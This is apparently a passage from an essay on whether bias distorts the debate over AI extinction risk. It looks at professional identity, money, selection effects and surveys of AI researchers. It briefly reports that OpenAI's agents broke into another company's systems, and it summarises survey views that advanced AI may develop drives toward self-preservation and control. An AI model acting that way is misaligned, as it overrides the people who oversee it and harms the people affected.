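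Bengio had read an early copy of *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell warns that people could lose control of superhuman AI. He followed the argument but hadn't taken in what it meant for his own career. He still felt good about his work, "somehow looking the other way" when it came to catastrophe. He explains that most people want to see themselves as good and their work as useful. To accept the danger, researchers have to consider that their work might help destroy what they care about. That is painful, so they put the thought aside or find comfort in reassuring arguments.

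This is motivated reasoning, and it could affect a researcher with no shares to protect. Bengio told TIME that it is like believing you have acted well all your life and then learning that you have been building a bomb.

But Bengio also had ordinary reasons for his earlier view. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to seem threatening. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two its mastery of language had impressed him, and he eventually concluded, with 90% confidence, that human-level AI was 5 to 20 years away. He then read more about AI safety and decided that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

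His identity as an AI researcher was the same in 2019 and in 2023, so it can't explain why he changed his mind, but the new evidence can. Identity might explain why he needed so much evidence, or why he took a whole winter and much of the spring to adjust. It's hard to tell from his account, because he is judging his former self by his present view. Kelly's point about opponents (Section 3) applies here too, since people who change their minds tend to see their old opinion as a departure from the correct one.

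### Testimony against interest

Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn people about the danger full-time, according to a 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten. He and Bengio both had reason to want AI to be safe, and in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* Bengio says he would really like someone to convince him there is no need to worry. Lawyers call warnings like theirs testimony against interest, and give them extra weight because the speaker had a motive to say the opposite.

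Suppose a researcher with this motive would warn the public with probability 0.5 if the danger were real and 0.05 if it weren't, a ratio of 10. His warning should raise a listener's estimate that the danger is real from 10% to about 53%, compared with 25% for the trusted researcher in Section 2.

The real ratio for Hinton and Bengio is probably lower than 10. Hinton was 75 when he left, so he risked less than a mid-career researcher would have, and both men have since won respect and attention for their warnings. Their warnings are not fully independent, since Bengio cites a talk by Hinton among his reasons. People also tend to hear about converts to their own side. A fair count would include any safety researchers who became less worried and said so, because they would also be speaking against their own interests.

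Advocates can also exaggerate such testimony. The BBC ran a headline saying Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work, and the Astral Codex Ten post quotes him as saying he regretted it. Bengio writes that he never told the BBC or anyone else he felt lost. He says he was reconsidering whether the direction of his work matched his values, which is milder than regret.

LeCun shared the award, and he isn't worried. All three men had spent decades on the same technology and became famous for it, so professional identity alone can't explain why two of them changed their minds and one didn't. It might weigh more on LeCun than on the others, but an accuser would have to show this without using LeCun's conclusion as proof. (He also runs an AI company, which is a separate charge.)

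### Academics and writers who feel threatened

AI can also threaten the professional identities of people who don't build it. In a 2026 essay, Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, a group of faculty and students that includes the philosopher Joshua May, argue that this threat leads academics, writers and artists to accept weak arguments against AI. They say these people want to condemn AI because it makes their work harder, competes with them and may devalue their skills. They also quote the psychologist Paul Bloom, who says that asking academics about ChatGPT is like asking taxi drivers about Uber.

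The essay examines the claims that language models are too unreliable for serious intellectual work, that using them does great harm to the environment, and that companies built them on theft. It estimates that a year of heavy use emits about 11 kilograms of carbon dioxide, compared with about 14 tonnes a year for the average American. On reliability, it says that people should compare a model with the help they would otherwise have, and that many critics have used only models that are several years out of date.

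Kumar and colleagues say they are not committing the genetic fallacy, and they accept that academics may know more than others about the institutions AI is affecting. So they check the arguments, as Lewis recommended. They infer motivated reasoning because they find the arguments weak and the motive obvious. But lack of experience with current models would explain some of the same mistakes without any motive.

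The pressure Kumar and colleagues describe could move a person's estimate of extinction risk in either direction. A novelist who wants to believe that AI can't write will find it easy to believe that it can't take over the world, while one who wants governments to stop AI may welcome the idea that it could kill everyone. Kumar and colleagues list extinction among the criticisms worth taking seriously. Their essay therefore supports the charge of bias against people who dismiss AI's abilities, only some of whom doubt the extinction risk for that reason.

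### Safety researchers have an identity to protect too

Someone who has spent fifteen years trying to prevent an AI catastrophe has a motive not to believe that the danger was small all along, because that would mean much of the work was unnecessary and the people who laughed at it were right. In his essay, Bengio asks people with strong positions on both sides, including himself, to look for the emotions behind their certainty. He is now known for his warnings, so the pressure that once delayed his concern about AI risk may also make him slow to give up that concern.

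An AI developer who accepts the danger may have to admit that he has done harm, while a safety researcher who stops believing in it has to admit only that she wasted time. She can often avoid admitting even that. If she lowers her estimate of the chance of extinction from 20% to 2%, she can still say that the risk is worth a career. Her professional identity gives her a much stronger motive to believe that the risk is worth working on than to defend any particular number.

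The developer can also accept a 10% risk and keep working by telling himself that others would build the technology less carefully, or that his own work makes it safer. Some people at AI companies do give estimates that high and stay. Professional identity can therefore distort a person's opinion of his own role without distorting his estimate of the risk.

### Which skeptics professional identity fits

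The charge of professional identity bias can apply to skeptics who build AI or have taught others to build it, such as Ng. It can't easily apply to the forecasters in the 2023 exercise, most of whom had no career in AI to defend. Even among AI researchers the pressure can't be overwhelming, since the median answer in the December 2024 survey was 10%. But professional identity and a lack of familiarity with safety research may both have helped to produce some of the very low answers.

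If professional identity biases researchers, they should judge an argument more harshly when it threatens their own work than when it threatens someone else's. An experimenter could ask AI researchers to rate an argument that a training method will produce systems nobody can control, naming the reader's own method in half the copies and a rival's in the other half. Lower ratings when the argument names their own method would be evidence of the bias, although some of the gap could come from researchers knowing that method better. Safety researchers could take the same test with a report that a suspected danger has turned out to be harmless, naming the danger they study in half the copies and a different one in the rest.

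## Checking the money on both sides

Accusations of financial bias are easier to check than those about personality because money leaves records. In the United States, political committees report their donors, public companies report their revenue, and people who resign sometimes disclose what they gave up. Observers still have to work out which way the money pushes people's estimates of AI risk, and how strongly.

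### How the sums compare

Anthropic alone took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025 (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). About $17 billion of the 2026 total came in the third quarter. The company has also committed roughly $895 billion to computing capacity and infrastructure (News, 2026, *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut*).

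Philanthropic spending on AI safety is harder to total because it comes from many foundations and private donors, and no regulator adds it up. One early gift was $10 million from Elon Musk, who agreed to give it after attending the first big conference on AI safety, according to Astral Codex Ten. Even if philanthropists now gave $1 billion a year, Anthropic would take in that much in under six days.

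The political money is better documented. Leading the Future is a super PAC that supports candidates who favor rapid AI development and light regulation. Super PACs are US political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not donate to candidates. NOTUS (2026) reports that the committee says it and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Official filings showed only $50.8 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). The larger figure includes money raised by nonprofit groups and may also include pledges. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave the super PAC $12.5 million in 2025, and together gave another $25 million in early 2026.

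Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave the super PAC Leading the Future $25 million and promised the same again. Brockman has since told his staff that he has no plans to make the second gift, calling the super PAC "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). The decision followed intense public criticism, so it is weak evidence that he changed his mind about regulation. He had also given $25 million to President Trump's super PAC, MAGA Inc. (The Decoder, *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman donates $25 million to Trump's MAGA Inc*).

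Public First Action, which campaigns for more government oversight of AI, has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Anthropic barred the use of its gifts for election advertising, but disclosed this only after journalists had assumed the money would pay for it, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own to a super PAC linked to the group, and Anthropic employees gave $2.15 million in one quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*.

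The table compares these sums with Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which averaged about $185 million a day.

| Sum | Amount | Time Anthropic took to receive as much |
|---|---|---|
| A year of AI safety philanthropy, if it came to $1 billion | $1 billion | about 5 days |
| Leading the Future and affiliates, by their own count | $125 million | about 16 hours |
| Public First Action | $80 million | about 10 hours |
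| Brockman's canceled gift | $25 million | about 3 hours |

Not all of the industry's money favors skeptics. Amodei, who runs one of the richest companies selling AI, warns that people could lose control of it. Nvidia bought some of the shares Anthropic sold in November 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*, although Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, has urged people not to panic about AI. Leading the Future's money doesn't necessarily come from skeptics either, since a donor can put the risk of extinction at 10% and still think that regulation would make things worse.

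### Why a bigger purse need not mean a bigger bias

AI companies have far more money than AI safety charities, but this doesn't mean that skeptics are that much more biased, because most of the companies' money pays for chips, electricity and buildings rather than opinions about extinction.

There is also a limit to how much money can distort testimony, because this kind of pressure can at most make a warning uninformative (Section 2). If a modest salary is already enough to make a researcher warn regardless of the facts, a salary a hundred times larger would not increase the bias.

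The financial pressure on a person depends on what she would lose by changing her mind. Suppose a safety researcher earns $120,000 from a foundation that would stop paying her if she decided AI was safe, and her next job would pay $90,000. An engineer at an AI company earns $500,000 and could earn $400,000 elsewhere if she decided AI was too dangerous to build. The researcher would lose a quarter of her income and the engineer a fifth, even though the engineer's employer may be a thousand times richer than the foundation.

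Neither woman would lose money by privately changing her estimate. The engineer's shares, for example, are worth the same whether she thinks the risk is 1% or 20%. Money directly affects what people say and where they work. It affects their beliefs more indirectly, partly through the discomfort of keeping a job they think is harmful.

Some well-known skeptics aren't under this pressure. Pinker works for Harvard, and the AI critic Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington. No one seems to have shown that an AI company pays either of them. Academics can still earn money from books and talks about AI, but striking opinions sell whether they are alarming or dismissive. Citing Anthropic's revenue as evidence that Pinker is biased fails Ballantyne's second condition, that the source of bias must apply to the person accused.

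Safety funders have much less money than AI companies, but they may support more of the people who argue about AI risk. If 60 of the 100 most active writers on the concerned side lived on safety grants, and 20 of the 100 most active skeptics worked for AI companies, the charge of financial bias would apply to three times as many concerned writers as skeptics. These numbers are invented, but an observer could collect the real ones by looking up who pays each writer.

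Large sums don't reliably buy the results donors want. Think Big, a committee funded mostly by Leading the Future, spent over $8 million opposing the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, a New York legislator who backed AI regulation, and he lost. But most of the candidates Leading the Future backed in close races in the November 2026 midterms lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. One of them, Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, had received more than $2 million in support.

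### How much sponsorship changes conclusions in medicine

Medical researchers have measured how funding affects published conclusions, because many studies test similar drugs and differ in who paid. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017), the best-known review of this question, combined 75 papers that compared studies sponsored by drug and device manufacturers with other studies. The sponsored studies reached conclusions favorable to the product 1.34 times as often as the other studies (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.51), and reported favorable results on whether the product worked 1.27 times as often.

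A favorable conclusion from a sponsored study is therefore weaker evidence, but still evidence. Suppose half of all new drugs work. Independent researchers praise a drug with probability 0.8 if it works and 0.2 if it doesn't, so they praise half of all drugs. Sponsored researchers would then praise about 67%, perhaps 90% of the drugs that work and 44% of those that don't. With these numbers, a drug has an 80% chance of working if an independent study praises it and about a 67% chance if a sponsored study does.

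Some of the difference may not be bias, since companies may pay for trials mainly when they already expect a drug to succeed. Similarly, a foundation that funds people who worry about AI will have worried grantees even if its money changes nobody's mind.

If grants shifted AI researchers as much as sponsorship shifts medical studies, and 30 of every 100 researchers without grants were concerned about AI risk, about 40 of every 100 with grants would be, which would be a real but modest bias.

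The comparison with medicine could mislead in either direction. Money may influence estimates of extinction risk more than it influences drug trials, because the estimates depend much more on judgment. A trial has patients and measured outcomes, which limit what a sponsored author can claim. But a drug company profits if its product looks good, while a foundation earns nothing if AI looks dangerous. Its staff may still be reluctant to hear that the danger is small if they care about being right or about having spent the money well.

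### Three stories in which warnings pay

People who say that commercial interest leads others to dismiss the danger assume that AI companies do better when the public feels safe. Some critics of the industry think the companies do better when the public is afraid. Alexander describes three versions of this idea and argues against them in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, an October 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten.

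In the hype story, companies warn about extinction to make their products sound powerful, since an AI that could kill everyone would seem able to do ordinary office work. Ng makes a similar charge against entrepreneurs who want to excite investors. The idea had reached British politics by September 2026, when the politician Darren Jones called for a treaty on superintelligence. He wrote that the debate ranged from fears about "the end of humanity" to claims of "marketing hype" before AI companies sold shares, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

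According to the distraction story, companies talk about extinction to draw press coverage away from harms that are already happening, such as plagiarism and water use. If this was the plan, it doesn't seem to have worked. When Coxon's warning spread in September, the public was already angry about data centers. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll from around that time in which 64% of people said it was not a good thing to build data centers rapidly and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. Lichtenberg thinks this anger made people more receptive to the warning, and that the two concerns reinforced each other.

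The third story is about *regulatory capture*, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. A company might warn that AI is dangerous so that the government will trust only a few large developers with it. The economics are plausible because safety rules often cost a large company about as much as a small one. A mandatory audit costing $20 million a year would be about 0.06% of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026, but 40% of the revenue of a startup that takes in $50 million. The startup might have to close, and the large company would lose a competitor.

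PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026) reports that some critics accuse Anthropic of wanting regulation to hinder competitors, and Amodei of hypocrisy for warning about AI while improving it. Anthropic says its concern is sincere.

Pure self-interest does not easily explain the rules Amodei has proposed. He wants independent auditors to test AI models, and he wants governments to have the power to stop the release of any that fail. That power would apply first to the most capable models, including Anthropic's. Other rich people in the industry, including Andreessen and Brockman, have spent millions opposing strict rules. They would have had little reason to do so if such rules were an easy way for large AI companies to get richer. But a company known for safety might still gain more than its rivals from a law that requires it.

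Supporting regulation and warning of danger have also created problems for Anthropic. The Trump administration, which prefers light regulation, has briefly shut down two of Anthropic's models over security concerns, and PYMNTS reports that the July donation to Public First Action could reignite the feud between the administration and the company. Several advocacy groups are suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. Anthropic will find it difficult to say it didn't know, because it has warned about such harm for years.

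### Who was worried before there was money in it

Alexander's first reply to the three stories is that experts without ties to large AI companies worry as much as those with them. He cites the AI Impacts survey, in which most respondents were academics, and the warnings of Hinton and Bengio.

This is good evidence against a corporate plot, because a plot can't easily explain why people outside the companies believe the same thing. It doesn't quite show that academics and company employees worry equally, since that would require separate figures for each group. Alexander also overstates his case when he says that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, because Hinton worked at Google until 2023.

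His second reply is that the heads of the AI companies were worried about AI before they started those companies. In October 2013, when Amodei didn't work in technology, he took part in a long debate about AI safety strategy with Yudkowsky and others. Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014, before he had any AI business. In February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

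These dates rule out the idea that the leaders invented their concern to sell a product, but money could still have influenced what they did with it later. Someone can sincerely hold a belief for ten years and still talk about it more when it is useful. Alexander himself says that the companies' warnings have recently grown much more dire. This happened as Anthropic prepared to sell shares, but OpenAI's agents had also just broken into another company's systems, so the timing fits either explanation.

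Altman also wrote in 2015 that ideal regulation "would slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", which a believer in regulatory capture could cite. He may have meant only that some developers are more careful than others. But most founders think they are among the good guys, so a founder could sincerely ask for rules that speed up the good guys and end up asking for rules that help himself.

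Another of Alexander's examples shows that people in one company can feel opposite pressures. In 2017 Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy. Hedley told the New Yorker that he presented a plan for avoiding an AI arms race, and that Brockman kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" Amodei later left with other employees and founded Anthropic. Anyone who accuses "the AI companies" of having a single motive would miss this dispute.

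### What happened when Anthropic sold its shares

Alexander also says the supposed plots would be incredibly dumb. The technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz gives a reason in his newsletter, Big Technology. He argues that warnings lead politicians to call for hearings and for pauses in building data centers, just when AI companies need to grow fast to justify their valuations. He thought the alarm after Coxon's resignation could hurt Anthropic's and OpenAI's planned share sales, and concluded that if the warnings were marketing, they were "a massive failure".

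Anthropic's sale provides a rough check on this. A company must tell investors about the risks it faces, and in September Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) asked how the lawyers would handle the possibility of ending civilization. Anthropic wrote in its October filing that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Risks took up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in the filing by SpaceX, which also owns an AI developer, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

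The length of the list is only weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe. The finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News, in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, that companies selling shares commonly disclose many risks. Investors can sue a company that hid a danger, so careful lawyers might mention a catastrophe that the company thought very unlikely.

Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic had expected to charge $70 to $78 a share, but it sold 980 million shares at $83 and raised $81.3 billion. On 19 November, the first day of trading, the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price. The same day, Amodei warned publicly that people might lose control of AI systems.

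Kantrowitz feared that the warnings would hurt the sale, but they did not visibly do so, at least for Anthropic. The price might have been higher without them, but nobody can observe that. A supporter of the hype story could say that the warnings helped, but Anthropic's thirteenfold revenue growth in a year is enough to explain the demand. Whether a warning is sincere depends on what the speaker expected when he gave it. If Amodei thought in September that calling for a slower pace would lower the price, he was speaking against his interest even if the price later rose.

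Anthropic's high share price doesn't show that investors dismiss the danger either. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone. If that happens, her Anthropic shares will be worthless, but so will her savings account and her house. She should compare investments by how they do in the other 90% of cases, where Anthropic may do very well. We can learn from the share price what investors expect from regulation and competition, but almost nothing about how likely they think extinction is.

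Anthropic's actions are mixed evidence of its sincerity. Amodei published his call to slow down on 12 September, and the company released a new version of its Opus model ten days later. In a sample week in July, only about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety work, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026). Someone who believed the danger was real and urgent might have devoted more to safety, but might also have thought that falling behind less careful rivals would make things worse.

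Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that, on the day of the sale, Amodei promised Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident its systems were safe and would not bend to business pressure. The promise will be more credible if the company delays a profitable model because of it. Anthropic told investors that new models drive its revenue, and it now has public shareholders who will notice a delay.

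### People who gave up money

The three stories about companies fit badly with employees who criticize their employer in public. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. He started a nonprofit that warns about AI, and he puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. (Alexander, who tells this story, wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, so he isn't a neutral witness.)

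Kokotajlo's refusal is strong evidence that he means what he says. A listener might start out thinking that a departing employee is equally likely to be sincere or insincere. If 20% of sincere employees would risk $2 million to speak freely, and only 2% of insincere ones would, the refusal raises her confidence that he is sincere from 50% to about 91%.

It is weaker evidence that he is right, since people sometimes give up a lot of money for mistaken beliefs. If the shares pushed him to worry less about the risk, he must have had strong reasons to leave anyway, or cared less about money than most people do. Either would make him credible about his motives, but only strong reasons would make him a better guide to the risk.

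Coxon left Anthropic about ten weeks before it sold its shares, and Alexander thinks he probably gave up millions of dollars. But Kantrowitz says that people who speak out against AI companies can make a good career of it, with podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at groups that lobby against AI. He adds that this doesn't invalidate their warnings.

A fair comparison would use the rewards Coxon could have expected, not those he got. Lichtenberg reports that Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. But when Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic in February with a similar warning, his post had about 1 million views in two days, and Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million. These cases gave Coxon reason to expect some attention but not fame, so the money he gave up probably outweighed the career benefits he could count on. The next employee to resign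 with a warning will have Coxon's example in mind, so listeners should give her resignation a little less weight.

Some of Coxon's former colleagues backed him without leaving. Hubinger did so publicly, and Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". If they owned shares, as employees of such companies usually do, they also had money at stake when they spoke. But they risked less than Coxon, because they kept their jobs and still owned whatever shares they had when the company went public.

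A safety researcher who gave up her grants to say that the danger was small would deserve the same credit as Kokotajlo and Coxon.

Yann LeCun's case tests whether people apply the same rule to a skeptic. Alexander mentions LeCun's lack of worry alongside his $3 billion AI company. That financial interest is real and fair to mention. But LeCun was dismissing fears about AI years before he founded the company, just as Amodei was expressing them years before he founded Anthropic. If the timing clears Amodei of faking his worry to make money, it also clears LeCun of faking his lack of worry.

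LeCun used to work for Meta, which also develops AI, and this complicates his defense. Amodei was already worried about AI when he had no job in technology. This difference is a reason to discount LeCun's reassurance somewhat more than Amodei's first warnings. But Amodei now runs a company worth well over a trillion dollars, so it is not a reason to discount LeCun's reassurance more than Amodei's current statements, unless someone can show that money pushes AI executives toward calm more than toward alarm.

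## Allowing for who joins each camp and who does the arguing

Even if money, pride and fear affected nobody's judgment, either camp could still give outsiders a distorted picture because of who chose to join it. This is a *selection effect*, a distortion that comes from who ends up in a group or sample.

### How careful people can form a lopsided group

Imagine that 1,000 people study the arguments that AI could cause extinction. The arguments persuade 300 of them, and 60 of those become AI safety researchers because they now think the problem is urgent. Only 7 of the other 700 specialize in the subject. Even if none of the 1,000 reasoned badly, an outsider who consults the 67 specialists will find that about 90% of them think the danger is serious, compared with 30% of everyone who studied the arguments.

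Specialists' agreement on their field's most disputed question owes less to who joined the field if they joined for unrelated reasons. Many climate scientists, for example, took up the subject because they were curious about oceans or ice, so who joined explains less of their agreement about warming. But people mostly enter AI safety because they already think AI might be dangerous.

Self-selection can make a large difference. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people who attended a Harvard event on the subject. Their median estimate, before the event, of the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment was between 40% and 60%. When AI researchers answered a very similar question in 2023, their median was 5%. Some of the gap has other causes, since the Harvard survey worded the question slightly differently, had people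 choose a range instead of entering a number, and took place more than two years later.

People convinced by the arguments that AI is dangerous are less likely to spend a career making it more powerful, so AI developers are also partly selected for being unconvinced.

### Who stays at an AI company

AI companies attract people who believe in AI's power, because someone who expects little from the technology has little reason to apply. The companies then lose some of their most worried employees. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found an AI alignment nonprofit, and later put the chance of doom soon after AI reaches human level at 50/50, according to Astral Codex Ten. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight. Others stay for reasons that have little to do with their estimates of the risk. Nanda said he would leave Google DeepMind if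 he didn't believe his work directly reduced the danger, SMARTmania reports.

Departures can change a company's average opinion without changing anyone's mind. If 20 of 100 employees put the risk at 50% and the other 80 put it at 5%, the average is 14%. If half of the worried group resigns, the average among those who remain falls to 10%. The ten who left also make the company's outside critics look more alarmed.

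Public testimony from insiders is also selective. The interviews with Nanda and Ladish belong to a series by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that found interviewees through its own contacts. Palisade acknowledges that safety teams are overrepresented and that those who agreed to talk were mainly people with something to say. The interviews show that some insiders are very worried, but not how many. Alexander's list of people who quit to raise the alarm has the same limit, because employees who leave for a better offer rarely announce their views on extinction.

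### Motivation gaps

Selection also affects who bothers to argue. In 2024 a critic of effective altruism who is skeptical of extinction by AI called this problem *motivation gaps*. People who think AI may well kill everyone have a strong reason to write essays, raise money and prepare answers to objections, while people who think it won't can read an article or two, find them unconvincing and move on.

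The critic compares this to religion. A man who has never thought about God gets a visit from two polite missionaries with well-prepared arguments. He wants to hear the other side, so he waits for atheists to knock on his door. None come, because hardly any atheists care enough to spend their weekends doing that. When he looks for atheists online, he finds mostly crude jokes. He concludes that God probably exists, when he has only learned that believers try harder to persuade people.

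By the critic's estimate, AI safety had about half a billion dollars in funding in 2024, while almost no organization existed to argue that AI won't cause extinction. The skeptics who wrote anyway tended to have some other motive, such as anger at the movement, political loyalty, money, dislike of a particular person, or the fun of mocking strange ideas. These motives often produce hostile or careless writing, so the poor quality of many attacks on AI risk is only weak evidence that the skeptics are wrong.

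In the earlier example of 1,000 readers, if one in ten of the persuaded and one in a hundred of the unpersuaded write a careful essay, the concerned side will have 30 essays and the other side 7. Even if all the writers are equally skilled and have equally good material, the best essay will come from the concerned side about 81% of the time.

Believers' greater motivation to argue is a reason not to judge by the number or polish of the essays, but a reader can still check whether a particular argument works. That motivation doesn't count in the skeptics' favor either. The people who warned that certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer were also more motivated than those who weren't concerned, and they were right.

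A reader worried about AI risk could object that a decisive refutation of the case for it needs only one author. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that such a refutation is possible, and a 60% chance that someone would have published it by now if it were. If she searches and finds none, her estimate should drop from 50% to about 29%. But if few skeptics care enough to look for one, the chance that someone would have published it might be only 20%, and her estimate should drop only to about 44%. The lack of a published refutation is still evidence that none is possible, but it is much weaker evidence when few skeptics are motivated to look.

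The gap has probably narrowed since 2024. The critic expected companies to start paying skeptics once regulation threatened their profits. Industry donors have since given tens of millions of dollars to fight strict rules, though the money goes to election campaigns rather than careful essays. Some of the better rebuttals come from people with a personal reason to write them, such as Barnett and his co-founders, whose company is a target of the warnings, and Pinker, whom Alexander had challenged.

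### Do people worry because they know more?

A common explanation of skepticism is that skeptics don't know the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this by asking AI experts what they knew about safety research and what they believed about the danger. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. About two-thirds were academics and a sixth worked in industry. Roughly a tenth were safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship program that supported the survey.

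Field found two clusters of belief. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off a misbehaving system, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives toward self-preservation and control. The division isn't clean. 77% of participants agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that people overstate those risks, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

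Many participants didn't know basic ideas in AI safety. For example, 63% had never heard of *instrumental convergence* or had only heard the name. The term refers to the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. (The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, but in the results this is the share who knew it at least fairly well.) The more familiar people were with the idea, the less they thought that others overstate the risks.

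Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But skeptics may also see no reason to study a field whose premise they find implausible. To see why a single survey can't separate these explanations, imagine that it produced these results for 100 researchers:

| | Worried | Not worried |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar with safety research | 18 | 12 |
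| Unfamiliar with it | 28 | 42 |

In one history, 40 of the 100 people are worried at the start. Thirty people, chosen at random, read about safety, and the reading persuades 6 of the 18 readers who weren't worried. In another, 46 are worried at the start, and 18 of them read about safety because they are worried. Twelve of the other 54 read about it out of curiosity, and nobody changes their mind. Both histories end with the numbers in the table.

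The link Field found is also weak. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that others overstate the risks was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. The few safety researchers in the sample might explain most of this correlation. They disagreed strongly that people overstate the risks, averaging 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, while academics averaged 3.27. Suppose the safety researchers rated their knowledge of instrumental convergence at 3.5 out of 4 and everyone else averaged 1.2. By a rough calculation, the difference between the two groups would then produce a correlation of about −0.2, even if knowledge and worry were unrelated among everyone else.

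Field also ran an experiment that could help separate the two explanations. Participants read one of four short passages, assigned at random. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly toward concern, but not enough to rule out chance. This counts a little against the idea that skeptics only need to hear the arguments. But reading a passage for under five minutes is a poor substitute for studying the subject, and only 87 people got past this part of the survey, or about 22 for each passage. A better experiment would give a random half of a group of AI researchers a full course on safety and ask the whole group for their estimates a year later.

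The most concerned participants in Field's study knew slightly less than the others about standard machine learning, so a skeptic could say that people fear AI because they don't understand how it works. The data support that claim about as well as they support the claim that skeptics are ignorant.

### A sample not chosen by opinion

One way to reduce these distortions is to invite people for a reason unrelated to their views on AI risk. AI Impacts does this by writing to every researcher it can reach who has published at certain leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, presents the survey round it conducted in December 2024. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies, and analyzed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median risk estimate was 10%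 (Section 1), and across three versions of the question 51% of researchers gave at least that much.

Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented among people who publish at these venues, because their employers publish less than they used to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential. Like pride in the technology, that optimism could raise or lower their estimates of the risk.

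A bigger worry is that most of the people invited didn't reply. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, read the questions for an earlier round and declined because he thought many of them reflected an "AI-doomer" point of view, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Some safety researchers wrote to AI Impacts to make sure their colleagues had received an invitation. AI Impacts acknowledges both problems in its *FAQ* but argues they are small. The invitation mentions only the future of AI progress, not risk, and AI Impacts pays people to take part, which should attract some who don't care about the subject.

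Its best evidence comes from the 2023 round, which asked people how much they had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about them little or very little gave a median risk of 5%, the same as the whole sample. People with almost no interest in the subject are unlikely to have joined the survey to promote a view of it. The matching medians also count somewhat against the idea that skepticism comes from ignorance, because then the people who had thought least should have given lower estimates.

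Christiano worked out how much a difference in response rates could matter in a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a summary of the 2023 round. If worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as the others, the 40% who gave at least a 10% chance would really be about 20%. For any true share *x*, the share among those who reply is

3*x* / (3*x* + 1 − *x*)

If worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as others, the 51% share among respondents in the 2024 round would correspond to a true share of about 26%. The median of the whole profession would then be below 10%, but a quarter of AI researchers would still see a substantial risk. The true share would fall to 9% only if worried researchers were ten times as likely to reply. About 54% of them would then have answered, compared with only about 5% of the others, which is hard to believe because the survey's invitation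 didn't mention risk.

Changes between rounds are also hard to interpret. The median doubled between 2023 and 2024, while the response rate fell from 15% to 10%. If mainly the less worried stopped replying, opinion changed less than the median did.

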